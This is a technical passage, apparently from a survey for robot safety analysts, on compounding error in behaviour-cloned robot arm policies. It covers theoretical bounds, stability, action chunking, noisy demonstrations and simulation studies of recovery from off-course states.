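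Spencer and colleagues also propose a way to reach growth of order $T\varepsilon$ in the middle regime without asking the expert again. A simulator estimates which states the policy will visit, and training gives more weight to demonstrations from those states. They could not show an advantage over behaviour cloning because the standard simulated tasks were too easy. With 25 demonstrations, cloning came close to the expert on most of them, scoring 5,349 against 5,496 on a walking task, for example. The experts in these tests were trained neural networks, which probably made them easy for another network to copy. Good scores on such benchmarks are weak evidence that a policy trained on human demonstrations will not drift.

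They add that feedback is especially strong when a policy receives its own previous action as input. In driving recordings, braking at one moment predicts braking at the next, so a policy that brakes once by mistake may keep braking. The arm that never left its rest pose in Cowling's study may be a similar case.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which the length of the task drops out altogether. Their policy learns to give high probability to the expert's actions, which is known as training with the logarithmic loss. They measure payoff instead of cost. Let $R$ be the largest total payoff a run can earn, $n$ the number of demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the class. Up to a constant and a term for the confidence level, the policy's shortfall from the expert is at most

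$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

This is consistent with the older bound. A per-step error $\varepsilon$ gives a chance of up to $T\varepsilon$ that a run departs from the expert's, and Foster and colleagues bound the departure of whole runs directly. Longer demonstrations contain more labelled steps, so the per-step error can fall as the task gets longer. If a policy would depart from the expert in one run in 100, and a run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, the policy loses at most one success per 100 runs, whether the task has 400 steps or 4,000. When the score adds up step by step, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to the task's length, but not to its square.

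The result requires a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in the same state. It also requires that the policy class contain the expert's policy and that the policy share its parameters across time. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with $T$, and the result would again depend on the task length. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. Dependence on length also returns when the class does not contain the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this last case and returns to methods in which the learner runs its own policy during training.

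### Which conditions a robot arm meets

A typical arm policy uses the same parameters at every step, because one network produces every action. Its total payoff is bounded if the developers score each run as a success or a failure. These two conditions are easy to meet, but the conditions on the expert are harder.

People are not deterministic in the sense that Foster and colleagues require. One demonstrator grips a cup by the rim and another by its side, and the same person may hesitate one day and not the next. The person's policy is also unlikely to be in the policy class. A demonstrator may look at the cup from an angle that no camera covers and remember where the table edge was, while the robot's policy has only its images and joint readings. Zeng and colleagues' finding that demonstrators act partly on memory is direct evidence of this mismatch. Most arms trained on human demonstrations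 are therefore probably in the middle or hard regime. The regime depends on whether the data contain recoveries, and developers who delete failed attempts make the hard regime more likely.

How easily a robot can recover from a mistake varies within a task. An arm can usually reopen its gripper or set down a leaning cup, but it cannot undo a spill. Before the cup leaves the table, $u$ may be a few dozen steps. Once the cup is above the shelf edge, $u$ may be all the steps left in the task.

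Counting mistakes suits a robot arm only roughly, because the bounds treat each action as either the same as the expert's or different. The arm's commands are continuous and almost never match the expert's exactly, so without a tolerance nearly every step would count as a mistake. A tolerance of a few millimetres makes the count meaningful again, but the count then leaves out smaller deviations, which can grow exponentially in some systems.

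### Using the bounds in a safety analysis

The intermediate number, $T\varepsilon$, is probably the most useful for a safety analyst because it is an upper bound on the chance that a run contains any mistake. If a team wants that chance below one in 10,000 for a 400-step task, the per-step error must be below $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 12 million held-out frames without a mistake, even if the frames were independent, which neighbouring frames are not. If Cowling's 13,372 held-out frames had contained no mistakes, they would have shown only that the chance was below about 9% per run. Twelve million frames also make up 30,000 runs of 400 steps, which is about how many closed-loop runs without a hazardous event the team would need to show a hazard rate below one in 10,000. Testing on recorded frames therefore needs about as much data as closed-loop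 testing, which would also not count mistakes that the robot corrects.

Measurements can also help estimate $u$ and $C$ in these bounds. If an expert takes the policy's place in the test that starts with a tilted cup, the extra steps give an estimate of $u$ for that deviation. Comparing the expert's result with the policy's would show how much of the possible recovery the robot achieves. Comparing how often cups lean in the demonstrations and in the policy's runs gives a rough lower limit for $C$.

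The worst-case bound, however, is of little use for predicting how often a particular robot will drift. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it allows 1,600 lost steps in a run of 400 steps. At the earlier error rate it allows 160 lost steps for an arm that actually loses 0.4. The bound also doesn't identify which states lead to lost steps, so an analyst who needs triggering conditions has to find those states another way.

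Counting mistakes also ignores how severe they are. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, note that earlier interactive methods neither need nor benefit from information about the cost of each action. In those methods, a harmless wobble and a swing towards someone's face can both count as one mistake. Ross and Bagnell extended the approach to use cost information, which Bagnell describes as, roughly, an estimate of how hard it would be for the teacher to recover from each mistake. Someone has to specify these costs, and for a hazard analysis they should include harm to people as well as task failure.

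All these bounds compare the policy with the expert, so a policy that exactly copies the expert's dangerous habit has $\varepsilon = 0$ and an extra cost of zero.

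## Control theory on when small errors grow or die out

The bounds above limit the number of mistakes, while control theory describes how the size of each one changes from step to step. Suppose a gripper should travel in a straight line to a cup but is 0.5 mm off to one side. If each step multiplies the deviation by 1.05, the gripper is about 66 mm off after 100 steps and will miss the cup. If the factor is 0.95, the deviation shrinks to about 0.003 mm.

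A learned policy also adds a new error at every step. Suppose it adds 0.5 mm each time, always to the same side. If each step also multiplies the existing deviation by 0.95, the total never exceeds $0.5/(1-0.95) = 10$ mm, however long the task lasts. With a factor of 1, it reaches 50 mm after 100 steps and keeps rising. With a factor of 1.05, it reaches about 1.3 metres after 100 steps. The policy adds the same error per step in all three cases. The results differ because of stability, the property that a small deviation shrinks over time.

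### The formal definition

A robot's state has many numbers in it, and a deviation may swell briefly before it dies out. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore use a broader definition, called exponential incremental input-to-state stability. It compares two runs of the same system. One has states $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and commands $u_1, u_2, \dots$, and the other has $x'_1, x'_2, \dots$ and $u'_1, u'_2, \dots$. The system is stable if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that, for every pair of runs and every step $t$,

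$$\|x_t - x'_t\| \le C\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1 - x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

The left side is the distance between the two runs at step $t$. The first term on the right bounds what remains of their initial difference and is multiplied by $\rho$ at every step. The second term adds up the differences between their commands, giving older differences less weight. $C$ allows for temporary growth. With $C = 3$, a deviation of 1 mm may grow to 3 mm before it fades. If the runs start in the same state and their commands never differ by more than $\delta$, they stay within $C\delta/(1-\rho)$ of each other. The 10 mm limit above is the case with $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.5$ mm.

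A system can be stable in two senses. Open-loop stability means that deviations fade when both runs receive the same commands regardless of their states. A hanging pendulum with some friction is open-loop stable, but a broom balanced on its end is not. Closed-loop stability means that deviations fade while a particular policy is in control, as when a skilled hand balances the broom. For closed-loop stability, the $u$ terms stand for disturbances added to the policy's commands.

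### Exponential error with a stable system and a stable expert

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound and Foster and colleagues' result both require a policy that usually matches the expert exactly, which is rarely possible when commands are continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues show that better learning does not solve this problem. A learner that sees the exact value of an unknown smooth curve at $n$ random points can estimate the curve elsewhere to within about $1/n$, but in the worst case its estimate is slightly wrong at almost every new point.

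The size of the error is the better measure, but a small size on the expert's data does not ensure a small deviation when the policy runs. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which the system is open-loop stable, the expert keeps it closed-loop stable, and both are smooth and deterministic. A learner with $n$ demonstrations can copy the expert's commands, in the states the expert visits, to within an error of order $\varepsilon_n$. For at least one task in the family, its error when it runs the policy for $T$ steps is still at least a constant times

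$$\min\left\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

$L$ limits how fast the policy's command may change as the state changes, and $M$ limits how fast that rate may change. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 131 for 100 steps and about 300 million for 400, so on long tasks the cap on the right sets the bound. More data helps slowly, since cancelling a factor of 131 takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations if $\varepsilon_n$ falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

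This result covers what Simchowitz and colleagues call simple policies, which have no memory, respond smoothly to the state, and have the same randomness, if any, in every state. A plain network trained to minimise squared error is one example. The result holds for any training method that uses only the expert's demonstrations, including reinforcement learning on recorded data.

If the system may be open-loop unstable, the factor rises to $2^T$. This applies to every method that learns only from the expert's own demonstrations, including methods that produce policies with memory or abrupt responses. For a task of 400 steps, the proof requires a state with at least 54 dimensions. A seven-joint arm has 14, counting positions and velocities, and each loose rigid object adds 12, so an arm among four objects has enough. Both results are worst cases, which establish that such tasks exist but leave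 open how many real tasks resemble them.

### Why a stable expert can have an unstable imitator

The proof for stable systems rests on two systems that a learner cannot tell apart from demonstrations. Each has two deviations, $p$ and $q$, and receives a command for each, $u_p$ and $u_q$. With one design constant set to 0.2, the first system is

$$p_{\text{next}} = 1.2p + 0.3q + u_p, \qquad q_{\text{next}} = -0.3p + 0.6q + u_q$$

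and the second is

$$p_{\text{next}} = -0.95p + 0.3q + u_p, \qquad q_{\text{next}} = 0.6q + u_q$$

With no commands, both settle to zero. The first does so only because the deviations are linked. When $p$ grows, it lowers $q$, which then brings $p$ back down.

In the demonstrations from this part of the task, $p$ is always zero and only $q$ varies. The expert responds to $q$ with $u_p = -0.3q$ in both systems, which keeps $p$ at zero. An imitator that copies this correctly cancels the $0.3q$ term, and in the first system that term was what pulled $p$ back. From then on, $p$ depends only on itself and on the imitator's own response to it, $u_p = ap$. The demonstrations contain no information about $a$, because $p$ was never anything but zero. Each step multiplies $p$ by the following factor:

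| Imitator's response to $p$ | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| None ($a = 0$) | 1.2 | −0.95 |
| The first expert's ($a = -1.2$) | 0 | −2.15 |
| The second expert's ($a = 0.95$) | 2.15 | 0 |
| Best compromise ($a = -0.125$) | 1.075 | −1.075 |

A negative factor makes the deviation change sides at each step, but whether the deviation grows depends only on the factor's size. Every choice of $a$ gives a factor larger than 1 in size in at least one of the systems. The first nonzero $p$ comes from another part of the task, where the expert follows a curve that is hard to learn exactly. A small copying error there is enough to start the growth.

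Stability is therefore a property of the expert and the system together, and an imitator that matches the expert only on the demonstrated states may not be stable. If demonstrators always grip the cup squarely, their data don't show how to correct a leaning cup, so that response is undetermined, like $a$. Developers who knew the system's equations could restrict training to policies that stabilise it, but they rarely know the equations for an arm that handles arbitrary objects.

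A policy with memory could also avoid this problem by observing how $p$ changed after one command and working out which system it was in. Simchowitz and colleagues describe such a strategy for a one-dimensional version, and others that alternate between responses or choose between them at random. These are illustrations more than robot designs. In their simulations of the difficult stable system, a Diffusion Policy did better than plain behaviour cloning, and action chunks improved it further. Commands of pure random noise avoided exponential growth and beat every learned policy, because the system settles when left alone. During a single training run of plain cloning, held-out error fell while closed-loop error rose. Cowling's robot tests had shown that held-out scores can mislead, and this construction provides one exact mechanism.

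### Longer chunks for a system that settles by itself

If feedback from an imperfect policy makes errors grow, the robot may do better with less feedback. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove this for open-loop stable systems. While the robot carries out a chunk of actions, the policy doesn't respond to the deviation, and the system's own stability shrinks it. The policy's next response may enlarge the deviation, but only by a limited factor, so a long enough chunk shrinks the deviation more than the response enlarges it.

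Suppose each new look can enlarge a deviation tenfold, and each step without feedback multiplies it by 0.8. Eleven steps between looks are then enough to shrink the deviation overall, because $10 \times 0.8^{11}$ is about 0.86. If each look can enlarge it a hundredfold, 21 steps are enough. The number of steps needed grows with the logarithm of the enlargement, so moderate chunks can be enough even for a poor policy. Under the theorem, the squared deviation from the expert's run, summed over the task, is at most a constant times the policy's squared error on the expert's data, and the constant does not depend on the length of the task.

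The theorem has four main conditions:

- The system is open-loop stable.
- The expert is deterministic and needs no memory.
- No policy under consideration responds to a small change of state with an arbitrarily large change of command.
- The chunks are ones that some policy would produce on some stable model of the system, although that model may be wrong.

The last condition is unusual, and ordinary training does not enforce it. Zhang and colleagues did not enforce it in their experiments either, but chunks still helped. On the difficult stable system, they trained policies with chunks of 1 to 16 steps on 100 demonstrations. All copied the expert almost perfectly, with training errors of at most $10^{-6}$, but the policies with the shortest chunks, which observed the system most often, drifted exponentially, while those with longer chunks did not.

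Another experiment used a simulated arm that has to hang a tool on a frame, from the robomimic benchmark. The expert was itself a trained policy, run without randomness and with access to the full state, so human memory and hidden information cannot explain why chunks helped. Success rose sharply when the robot carried out somewhat longer chunks, and fell when they became too long. Predicting many steps but carrying out only one helped much less, as the theory implies, because the policy still reacts at every step.

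Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, reach a related result without assuming that deviations fade, only that neither the system nor the policy magnifies a difference. A deviation $\delta$ can then carry over to the next step in full, and the policy's response to it can add another $\delta$, so the deviation may double at every step and reach $2^T$ times its original size. With chunks of $k$ steps, the policy's response to one observation adds at most $\delta$ per step, so the deviation grows by at most a factor of $k+1$ per chunk and $(k+1)^{T/k}$ over the task. For a 100-step task, chunks of 50 steps reduce this factor from about $10^{30}$ to 2,601.

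Lazzati and colleagues prove the same bound for a policy that chooses a new command at every step from an observation $k$ steps old. Such a policy benefits because it reacts to older states, which have drifted less. They also find other reasons why chunks help, so a chunked policy's success is weaker evidence that its task is stable.

### Noise in the demonstrations for a system that does not

For an unstable system, a better policy class cannot remove the exponential factor, so the data have to change. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert's states are spread widely enough around its usual path. Under those conditions, the bound on the error grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Expert demonstrations are rarely so varied by nature. Zhang and colleagues' second remedy creates the variety by adding small random disturbances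 to the expert's commands, in four steps:

1. Record half of the demonstrations normally.
2. In the other half, add random noise to each command before the robot carries it out.
3. Store the command that the expert intended, without the noise.
4. Train one policy on all the data by ordinary behaviour cloning.

The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, and the expert's next command shows how to return. The noise doesn't have to push the robot in every direction. Noise and a policy's errors both reach the system through the commands, so noise produces the most varied data in the directions where errors grow fastest.

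The theorem assumes that the expert can stabilise the system and that the system, the expert and the learned policy are all smooth. The noise must stay below a limit set by that smoothness. The summed squared deviation is then at most of order $T/\sigma^2$ times the policy's squared error on the mixed data, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. This bound has a factor of $T$ in place of the exponential factor, and it tightens as the noise increases up to the limit.

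A counterexample shows why half the runs should be free of noise. Suppose the expert moves to a target in one step and stays there. Random displacements in many dimensions nearly all have a similar length, so with noise the expert lands about $\sigma$ from the target every time. A policy could match every noisy run and still give a wrong command at the target itself, where every noise-free run ends.

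The experiments used two bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, and Humanoid, a walking figure that can fall over. Policies trained by reinforcement learning served as experts, and each demonstration lasted 300 steps. Zhang and colleagues trained five policies per setting and ran each 100 times. They compared noise with methods, including DAgger, that collect data in five rounds and adapt to the learner between rounds.

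On HalfCheetah, sufficiently strong noise did far better than plain cloning and about as well as the methods with several rounds of data collection. On Humanoid, plain noise was reliable, while the multi-round methods sometimes did worse because early policies fell or the adapted noise was too aggressive. Storing the noisy commands instead of the intended ones was catastrophic on HalfCheetah. Executing action chunks was also catastrophic there, because nothing stabilises the body between observations. Chunking had helped the simulated arm, and this difference fits the theory well.

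From the theorem and these tests, Zhang and colleagues conclude that, in theory, one round of noisy demonstrations is enough, without repeatedly asking the expert about states the learner has reached. This appears to contradict the case for DAgger because the two rest on different assumptions. DAgger's guarantee does not require smoothness and holds even if no policy in the learner's class can copy the expert. The noise theorem is useful only if the learner can get a low error on the mixed data, including the states just off the expert's path. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much repeated interaction with the expert adds in practice.

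### DART and the right amount of noise

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) had already used noisy demonstrations in *DART*, adding noise to a supervisor's commands. To match the noise to the learner's errors, they trained a first policy, measured how its commands differed from the supervisor's, and gave the noise a similar shape and strength, scaled to the error they expected from the final policy. In four simulated walking and running tasks, DART matched DAgger. During data collection on the Humanoid task, DART lowered the supervisor's score by only 5%, whereas DAgger ran policies that scored over 80% lower than the supervisor. This difference matters for hazard analysis because a low score on Humanoid usually means a fall, and a real robot would fall during training.

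Laskey and colleagues also tested DART with four human supervisors, who taught a Toyota robot to push clutter aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. Each policy learned from 40 demonstrations, the first 10 without noise. DART succeeded in 79% of trials and behaviour cloning in 49%. With stronger noise, DART's success rate fell to 72%, possibly because the supervisors found the robot harder to steer. A separate planned movement then grasped the bottle, so the percentages don't measure how well a policy recovers from a bad grasp.

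In Laskey and colleagues' simulations, untuned noise of equal strength in every direction performed badly and led to unsafe policies, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that such noise works. The results probably differ because Laskey and colleagues added more noise. Their untuned noise had a standard deviation of 1 on every command, while Zhang and colleagues' strongest HalfCheetah noise was about 0.4 per command, on a scale from −1 to 1. Laskey and colleagues also used only one clean demonstration, whereas half of Zhang and colleagues' demonstrations were clean. A team that adopts the method should tune the noise on its own robot, even though the theorem doesn't require the noise to have a particular shape.

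### Where the assumptions hold for a real arm

An arm moving through free space probably meets the conditions of the chunking theorem when its policy outputs target positions. A fast low-level controller drives the joints towards each target, so an arm that starts 5 mm off course ends up near the same place as one that starts on course. Lazzati and colleagues note that errors grow only mildly here even without chunks. If the next position is roughly the commanded one and the policy doesn't magnify differences, the deviation grows by at most $\varepsilon$ per step. Summed over a task of $T$ steps, the deviation is of order $T^2\varepsilon$, or $T^2\varepsilon/k$ with chunks of $k$ steps.

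If the policy outputs displacements from the arm's current position, such as "3 mm to the right", an initial offset of 5 mm stays at 5 mm. The factor is then 1, and the arm does not meet the formal definition of stability. An arm under direct torque control does not meet it either, because nothing pulls the arm towards a target.

The state in the formula also includes the cup. When the fingers close, a difference of a millimetre can decide whether they hold the rim or knock the cup over. Suppose two grasps on either side of that threshold lead to cup positions 50 mm apart. If the grasps differ by 1 mm, $C$ must be at least 50, and if they differ by 0.1 mm, it must be at least 500. Because the grasps can be arbitrarily close, no constant is large enough and the definition fails. The dynamics also lack the smoothness that the noise theorem needs. Slipping has a similar threshold, where the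 load on the cup exceeds the friction that holds it. Laskey and colleagues list noncontinuous dynamics among the reasons manipulation is hard to learn. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some applications are not strictly smooth and expect their results to extend to piecewise smooth systems, but they haven't proved it.

Contact can also reduce errors. Two flat fingers closing on a cup can push it towards the middle, and a wall at the back of a shelf can straighten it. Longer action chunks helped in the tool-hanging task, which also involves contact. A remedy may therefore work outside the conditions of its theorem, but a team would have to show this by testing. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* checks the stability condition state by state instead of assuming it holds for a whole task.

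For the cup task, the results probably apply as follows:

| Phase | What happens to a small deviation | Remedy with theoretical support |
|---|---|---|
| Arm moves to target positions in free space | It fades without new observations | Longer chunks |
| Fingers close near the rim | A threshold decides the outcome | None |
| Arm carries a firmly held cup | It fades, since the cup moves with the arm | Longer chunks |
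| Cup turns slowly in a loose grip | It may grow, but an expert could set the cup down | Noisy demonstrations, if the motion is smooth |
| Cup falls | It is permanent | None |

The table also shows that long chunks suit the firmly held cup but are dangerous for the loose one, because the arm keeps lifting without a new observation. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem when they combined the remedies. With long chunks, the policy doesn't observe the states in between, so the expert's corrections for the noise look like random variation in the training data.

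Adding noise also takes more care on a real arm than in a simulator. Noise strong enough to make cups lean in the demonstrations will sometimes make one fall, so the team has to collect this data with nobody in reach and nothing hot in the cup. Zhang and colleagues doubt that equal noise in every direction is desirable for highly dexterous work. A team could add noise only while the arm approaches and carries the cup, and start some demonstrations with a cup already tilted in the gripper, so the expert can show the recovery without first causing the error.

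## Simulation experiments that push policies off course

Control theory gives conditions under which a deviation fades, but engineers can rarely check them on paper for a robot arm holding a cup. A simulator can repeatedly restore the arm, cup and table to exactly the same state, so a researcher can run one moment of a task normally, run it again with a small push, and compare the two. Experiments from 2026 use this method to measure whether deviations grow and whether policies recover from bad states. Other experiments suggest that some failures that look like drift start because the policy has no memory.

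### How often a small error grows

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, an October 2026 preprint, independent researcher Aryan Goyal ran this comparison at many thousands of states in twelve simulated tasks, including moving a can, hanging a tool on a frame and opening a drawer. At each state, the simulator replays the recorded actions that followed, then returns to the same state and replays them with a random error added to the first movement command. The error is about as large as those the trained policy makes on held-out demonstrations, and the result is an average over eight repetitions with different errors.

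Let $d_j$ be the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs after $j$ steps. If every step multiplies the deviation by the same factor, the logarithm of $d_j$ follows a straight line, so Goyal fits

$$\log d_j \approx \alpha + \lambda j$$

The slope $\lambda$ is the growth rate, and $e^\lambda$ is the growth factor per step. For demonstration states in the tool-hanging task, the median $\lambda$ is 0.026, which gives a growth factor of about 1.026 per step and nearly 1.9 over 24 steps.

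A state counts as unstable if the fitted deviation at least doubles over the fitting window, normally 24 steps, and as stable if it falls by at least half. For either label, the average slope must also be at least 2.365 standard errors from zero, so that its sign is unlikely to be due to chance. All other states are unresolved. The table gives the percentage of demonstration states with each label when the recorded actions continue without new observations.

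| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Unresolved, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps | Unresolved, 8 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 0.0 | 78.9 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 69.7 |
| Moving a can | 2.9 | 82.0 | 15.1 | 1.4 | 38.0 | 60.6 |
| Hanging a tool | 1.4 | 67.4 | 31.3 | 1.2 | 33.2 | 65.6 |
| Coffee | 5.5 | 76.1 | 18.4 | 5.2 | 52.8 | 42.0 |
| Opening a drawer | 2.5 | 93.2 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 19.3 | 77.3 |

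Stable states were rare in all twelve tasks, at most 5.5% over 24 steps and 6.8% over eight. The unresolved class is large mainly because deviations changed little. Of the slopes that were steep enough, 90% to 99% also had a clear sign. At a typical unresolved state, a 5 mm offset therefore ends up between 2.5 and 10 mm after 24 steps. This can still be a problem, because a policy's repeated errors add up if they don't fade.

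The share of states counted as unstable depends heavily on the number of steps in the window. The two runs usually separate quickly in the first few steps and then stay roughly the same distance apart. An eight-step window covers mostly the period when they are separating, while a 24-step window also averages in the later steps, when the distance is roughly constant. A figure such as "70% of states are unstable" means little without the number of steps.

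Goyal repeated the test on ten of the tasks with a trained policy in control, which chose a new action after every step. Both runs used the same random numbers, so the policy's randomness could not make them diverge. New observations often stopped a deviation from clearly growing, but they seldom made it shrink. Each task had only 3 to 88 stable states and hundreds that were not stable. Hardly any of the states where an error grew without new observations became stable once the policy could respond. In the cup example, such a policy would often keep the tilt from getting worse without straightening the cup.

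The policies had learned from demonstrations without added disturbances. Goyal suggests training them on disturbed states, as the noise methods do, but did not test this. The test adds a single error, only to the movement part of the command, so it doesn't show how errors accumulate over a run. It also compares the disturbed run with the undisturbed one without scoring the task, so a policy that responds to a push by gripping the cup from the other side would show a large deviation even if it succeeded. Replanning after every step is also unusual for most of these policies, which were built to carry out several actions at a time.

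Goyal also trained a network to predict from camera images and joint readings whether an error at a given state would grow. On demonstration states from the tool-hanging task, it scored 0.91 at separating stable from unstable states, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A hazard analysis team could use such a network to find the sensitive moments of a task, but this score excludes the unresolved states, which were two thirds of the tool-hanging total.

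### Starting from a state that went wrong

Small random pushes say little about recovery from a serious mistake. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRecover*, therefore collected 2,000 states in which a run had already gone wrong and started policies from there. Half come from RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots, and half from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. They made and selected the states as follows:

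1. Record runs that go off course. On RoboTwin, these are failed runs by four policies. On LIBERO, some are failed runs, others have random noise on the movement commands during the first 150 steps, and the rest come from a person who steers the simulated arm into trouble on purpose.
2. Have three annotators mark the point where the deviation has set in for good. They discard the point if the policy later gets back on track by itself.
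3. Let four policies try to finish the task from that point, five times each. Keep the state if between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeed.
4. Replay the recorded actions from the start of the task to rebuild the state. Keep it only if the gripper and the objects end up within 2 mm of where they were.

This resembles a large-scale version of the test that starts an arm with a cup already tilted in its gripper. Li and colleagues then compared how general-purpose policies performed from ordinary and off-course starts, using 200 test states on each platform. The figures are success rates in per cent.

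| Policy | LIBERO, ordinary start | LIBERO, off course | RoboTwin, ordinary start | RoboTwin, off course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.2 | 64.4 | 34.5 | 32.6 |
| Fast-WAM | 96.8 | 54.0 | 81.0 | 49.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.8 | 52.1 | – | – |
| UnifoLM | 98.8 | 48.0 | – | – |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.7 | 46.8 | – | – |
| π0 | 85.2 | 37.8 | – | – |
| LingBot-VA | – | – | 83.8 | 59.5 |
| X-VLA | – | – | 54.3 | 49.8 |
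| LingBot-VLA | – | – | 64.3 | 43.2 |
| SmolVLA | – | – | 42.7 | 33.0 |

UnifoLM had the highest success rate on LIBERO from ordinary starts but finished fewer than half of the tasks from off-course states. π0.5 had a lower success rate from ordinary starts and recovered most often. A success rate from ordinary starts is therefore a poor guide to recovery. Because the screening in step 3 removed states that were nearly always or almost never recoverable, the recovery rates do not estimate how often a robot in use would recover, and the differences between policies are more informative. In addition, only 42 of the 200 LIBERO test states came from a policy's own errors.

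Recovery also depended on the stage of the task. On RoboTwin, LingBot-VA recovered from a badly positioned gripper in 86% of attempts while approaching an object, but in only 22% while placing one. Fast-WAM recovered in 65% of the placing cases. The groups are small, with 44 and 23 states, but LingBot-VA's gap between the stages is large, and a single recovery rate for "wrong grasp" would not show it.

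### One policy's dead end

Li and colleagues recorded which policy had caused each state that came from a failed run. On RoboTwin, a policy that tried again from its own bad states succeeded in 15% to 20% of attempts. Every other policy did better from the same states, and the best one in each group reached 58% to 70%. The tasks were therefore still physically possible, but the policy that had caused the problem usually did not respond suitably.

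Some of this gap follows from how the states were chosen. They come from runs that the original policy failed, and step 3 keeps only states from which at least one of the four screening policies can succeed. This selection less easily explains the size of the gap, because LingBot-VA took no part in producing or screening the RoboTwin states and still recovered in 54% to 70% of attempts in every group. LIBERO shows a similar pattern for the two policies with the most states, but those groups contain only 16 and 12 states.

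These states have a modest $u$ in the counting bounds, so an expert could recover easily, but the policy that made the mistake usually could not. In a small trial on 50 such states from LIBERO, a person who took control of the simulated arm finished the task in 82% of cases.

Tests that change the surroundings don't predict recovery well either. LIBERO-Plus, another benchmark, alters the lighting, camera angle, layout and other conditions before a run begins. Cosmos-Policy scored 82.2% on it and Fast-WAM 51.5%, but from Li and colleagues' off-course states the two were about equal, at 52.1% and 54.0%. The comparison is rough because the LIBERO-Plus scores come from earlier publications with different training and test details. The result still matters for SOTIF because a test campaign built on a list of environmental triggering conditions resembles LIBERO-Plus, and a policy could pass it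 without being able to recover from a bad grasp.

### Going back or handing over

Li and colleagues also tried to raise π0.5's success rate on the 200 LIBERO test states. The policy succeeded in 64.4% of attempts without intervention and in 74.0% when it started 30 steps before the marked point. The policy was the same, so the improvement must come from the earlier state, where less had gone wrong.

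The second remedy left the starting point unchanged and handed control to a correction policy for 30 steps before returning it to π0.5. The correction policy had learned from other policies' successful runs in situations where π0.5 usually failed. This raised the success rate to 71.2%. The method can replace an expert who labels the learner's states, and it takes less effort, but it requires another policy that can recover from those states.

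Both remedies did slightly better when a monitor decided when to use them. For the monitor, Li and colleagues retrained a model that reads images and text so that it classifies each moment as before or after the marked point. The first alarm triggers the remedy, and monitoring then stops. With the monitor, going back reached 77.0%, a gain of 3 points, and the correction policy reached 75.5%, a gain of 4.3 points. The 95% interval for π0.5 without help spans about ten points, so the monitor's contribution is uncertain.

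The monitor's errors also matter more outside this test. Every run in the test began in a state that had already gone wrong, so false alarms did little harm. In a check on RoboTwin, the monitor flagged 86% of the moments after the marked point and wrongly flagged 13% of those before it. Ordinary runs last several hundred steps, so a monitor that acts on a single positive reading would probably interrupt many runs that were going well. The 13% may overstate the problem, because moments just before the marked point can look much like those just after it.

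Returning to an earlier state is also easier in a simulator than with a real robot. Resetting the simulation by 30 steps restores the objects as well as the arm. A real arm can retrace its path, but that does not undo changes to the objects, such as a cup slipping in the gripper.

### Getting stuck in a familiar state

A policy can also fail in a state that appears many times in its demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrator always pauses for ten steps above the cup before closing the gripper. The ten images are nearly identical, so a policy that receives only the last one or two cannot tell whether it has waited for one step or nine. Without memory of the earlier steps, it may close the gripper too early or keep waiting until time runs out.

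Zeng and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the expert. They used four simulated tasks: screwing a leg into a table top, pushing a T-shaped block to a target, fitting a gear, and doing kitchen chores. Their policies received two images, predicted 15 actions, and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before the next observation. One group of policies learned from human demonstrations, and the other learned from automated experts that based their decisions only on what the policy could also observe.

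Policies trained on human demonstrations succeeded most often at a medium execution horizon on every task. Policies trained on the memoryless experts did best when they took a new observation after every step or nearly every step, and their success fell as the horizon grew. For the table-leg task, Zeng and colleagues then gave the automated expert some human habits, including pauses of hidden length, a plan fixed at the start of each run, and a hidden number of attempts to line up the leg. With these changes, the medium horizon was best again.

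The failures fit this explanation. With short horizons, the arm hovered over the table leg and repeated the alignment without picking the leg up. In the kitchen, it switched from one chore to another halfway and completed neither. A longer horizon helps because the arm continues one movement past the ambiguous moment before the policy chooses again. If a loop of movements takes six steps, an arm that always carries out eight steps at a time cannot get trapped in it.

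For comparison, Zeng and colleagues also tried to reduce compounding error on the table-leg task. If compounding error were the main reason to use long horizons, short horizons should then have worked best.

- **More data.** With 100 demonstrations, even policies that learned from the memoryless expert did best at a horizon of four steps, which points to compounding error. With 200 to 1,000, this preference disappeared. For the expert with memory, extra data moved the best horizon only slightly.
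- **Corrections.** In three rounds, a person marked where each failed run first went wrong, and the automated expert showed the way out from there. Each round added 40 corrections. The best horizon shifted slightly for the memoryless expert and not noticeably for the other.
- **Noisy demonstrations.** Some settings raised success, but the best horizon did not clearly shift. The noise also hid some of the expert's intentions from the policy, so Zeng and colleagues do not regard this as a clean test.

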